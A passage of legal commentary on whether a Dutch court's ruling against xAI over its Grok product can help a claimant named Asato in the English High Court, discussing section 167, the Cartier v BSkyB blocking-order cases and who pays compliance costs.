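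The Amsterdam ruling does not bind the High Court, but the judge there applied rules nearly the same as Britain's to the same company and product. Asato's lawyers will want to quote the passage about xAI's control over Grok. They cannot simply ask for the same result, though, because a judge could not make an order under section 167 without deciding whether xAI is responsible.

English courts can sometimes make orders against companies that have done nothing wrong. In *Cartier v BSkyB* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld orders that made internet providers block websites selling counterfeit luxury goods. Asato could ask for a similar order if she proved that Grok's users had wronged her but not that xAI had. But when *Cartier* reached the Supreme Court in 2018, the judges held that the trade mark owners should normally pay an innocent provider's costs of complying. Asato could hardly afford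 to pay for changes to Grok, so she has good reason to keep arguing that xAI is a wrongdoer and not an intermediary.

The form of the Dutch order would also have to change for use in England. It does not list the safeguards xAI must use, and it makes the company pay the daily penalty to Offlimits, whereas a fine for contempt in England goes to the state. But if xAI tells the High Court that no filter is perfect, Asato's lawyers can point out that it said the same in Amsterdam and the judge still granted the ban.
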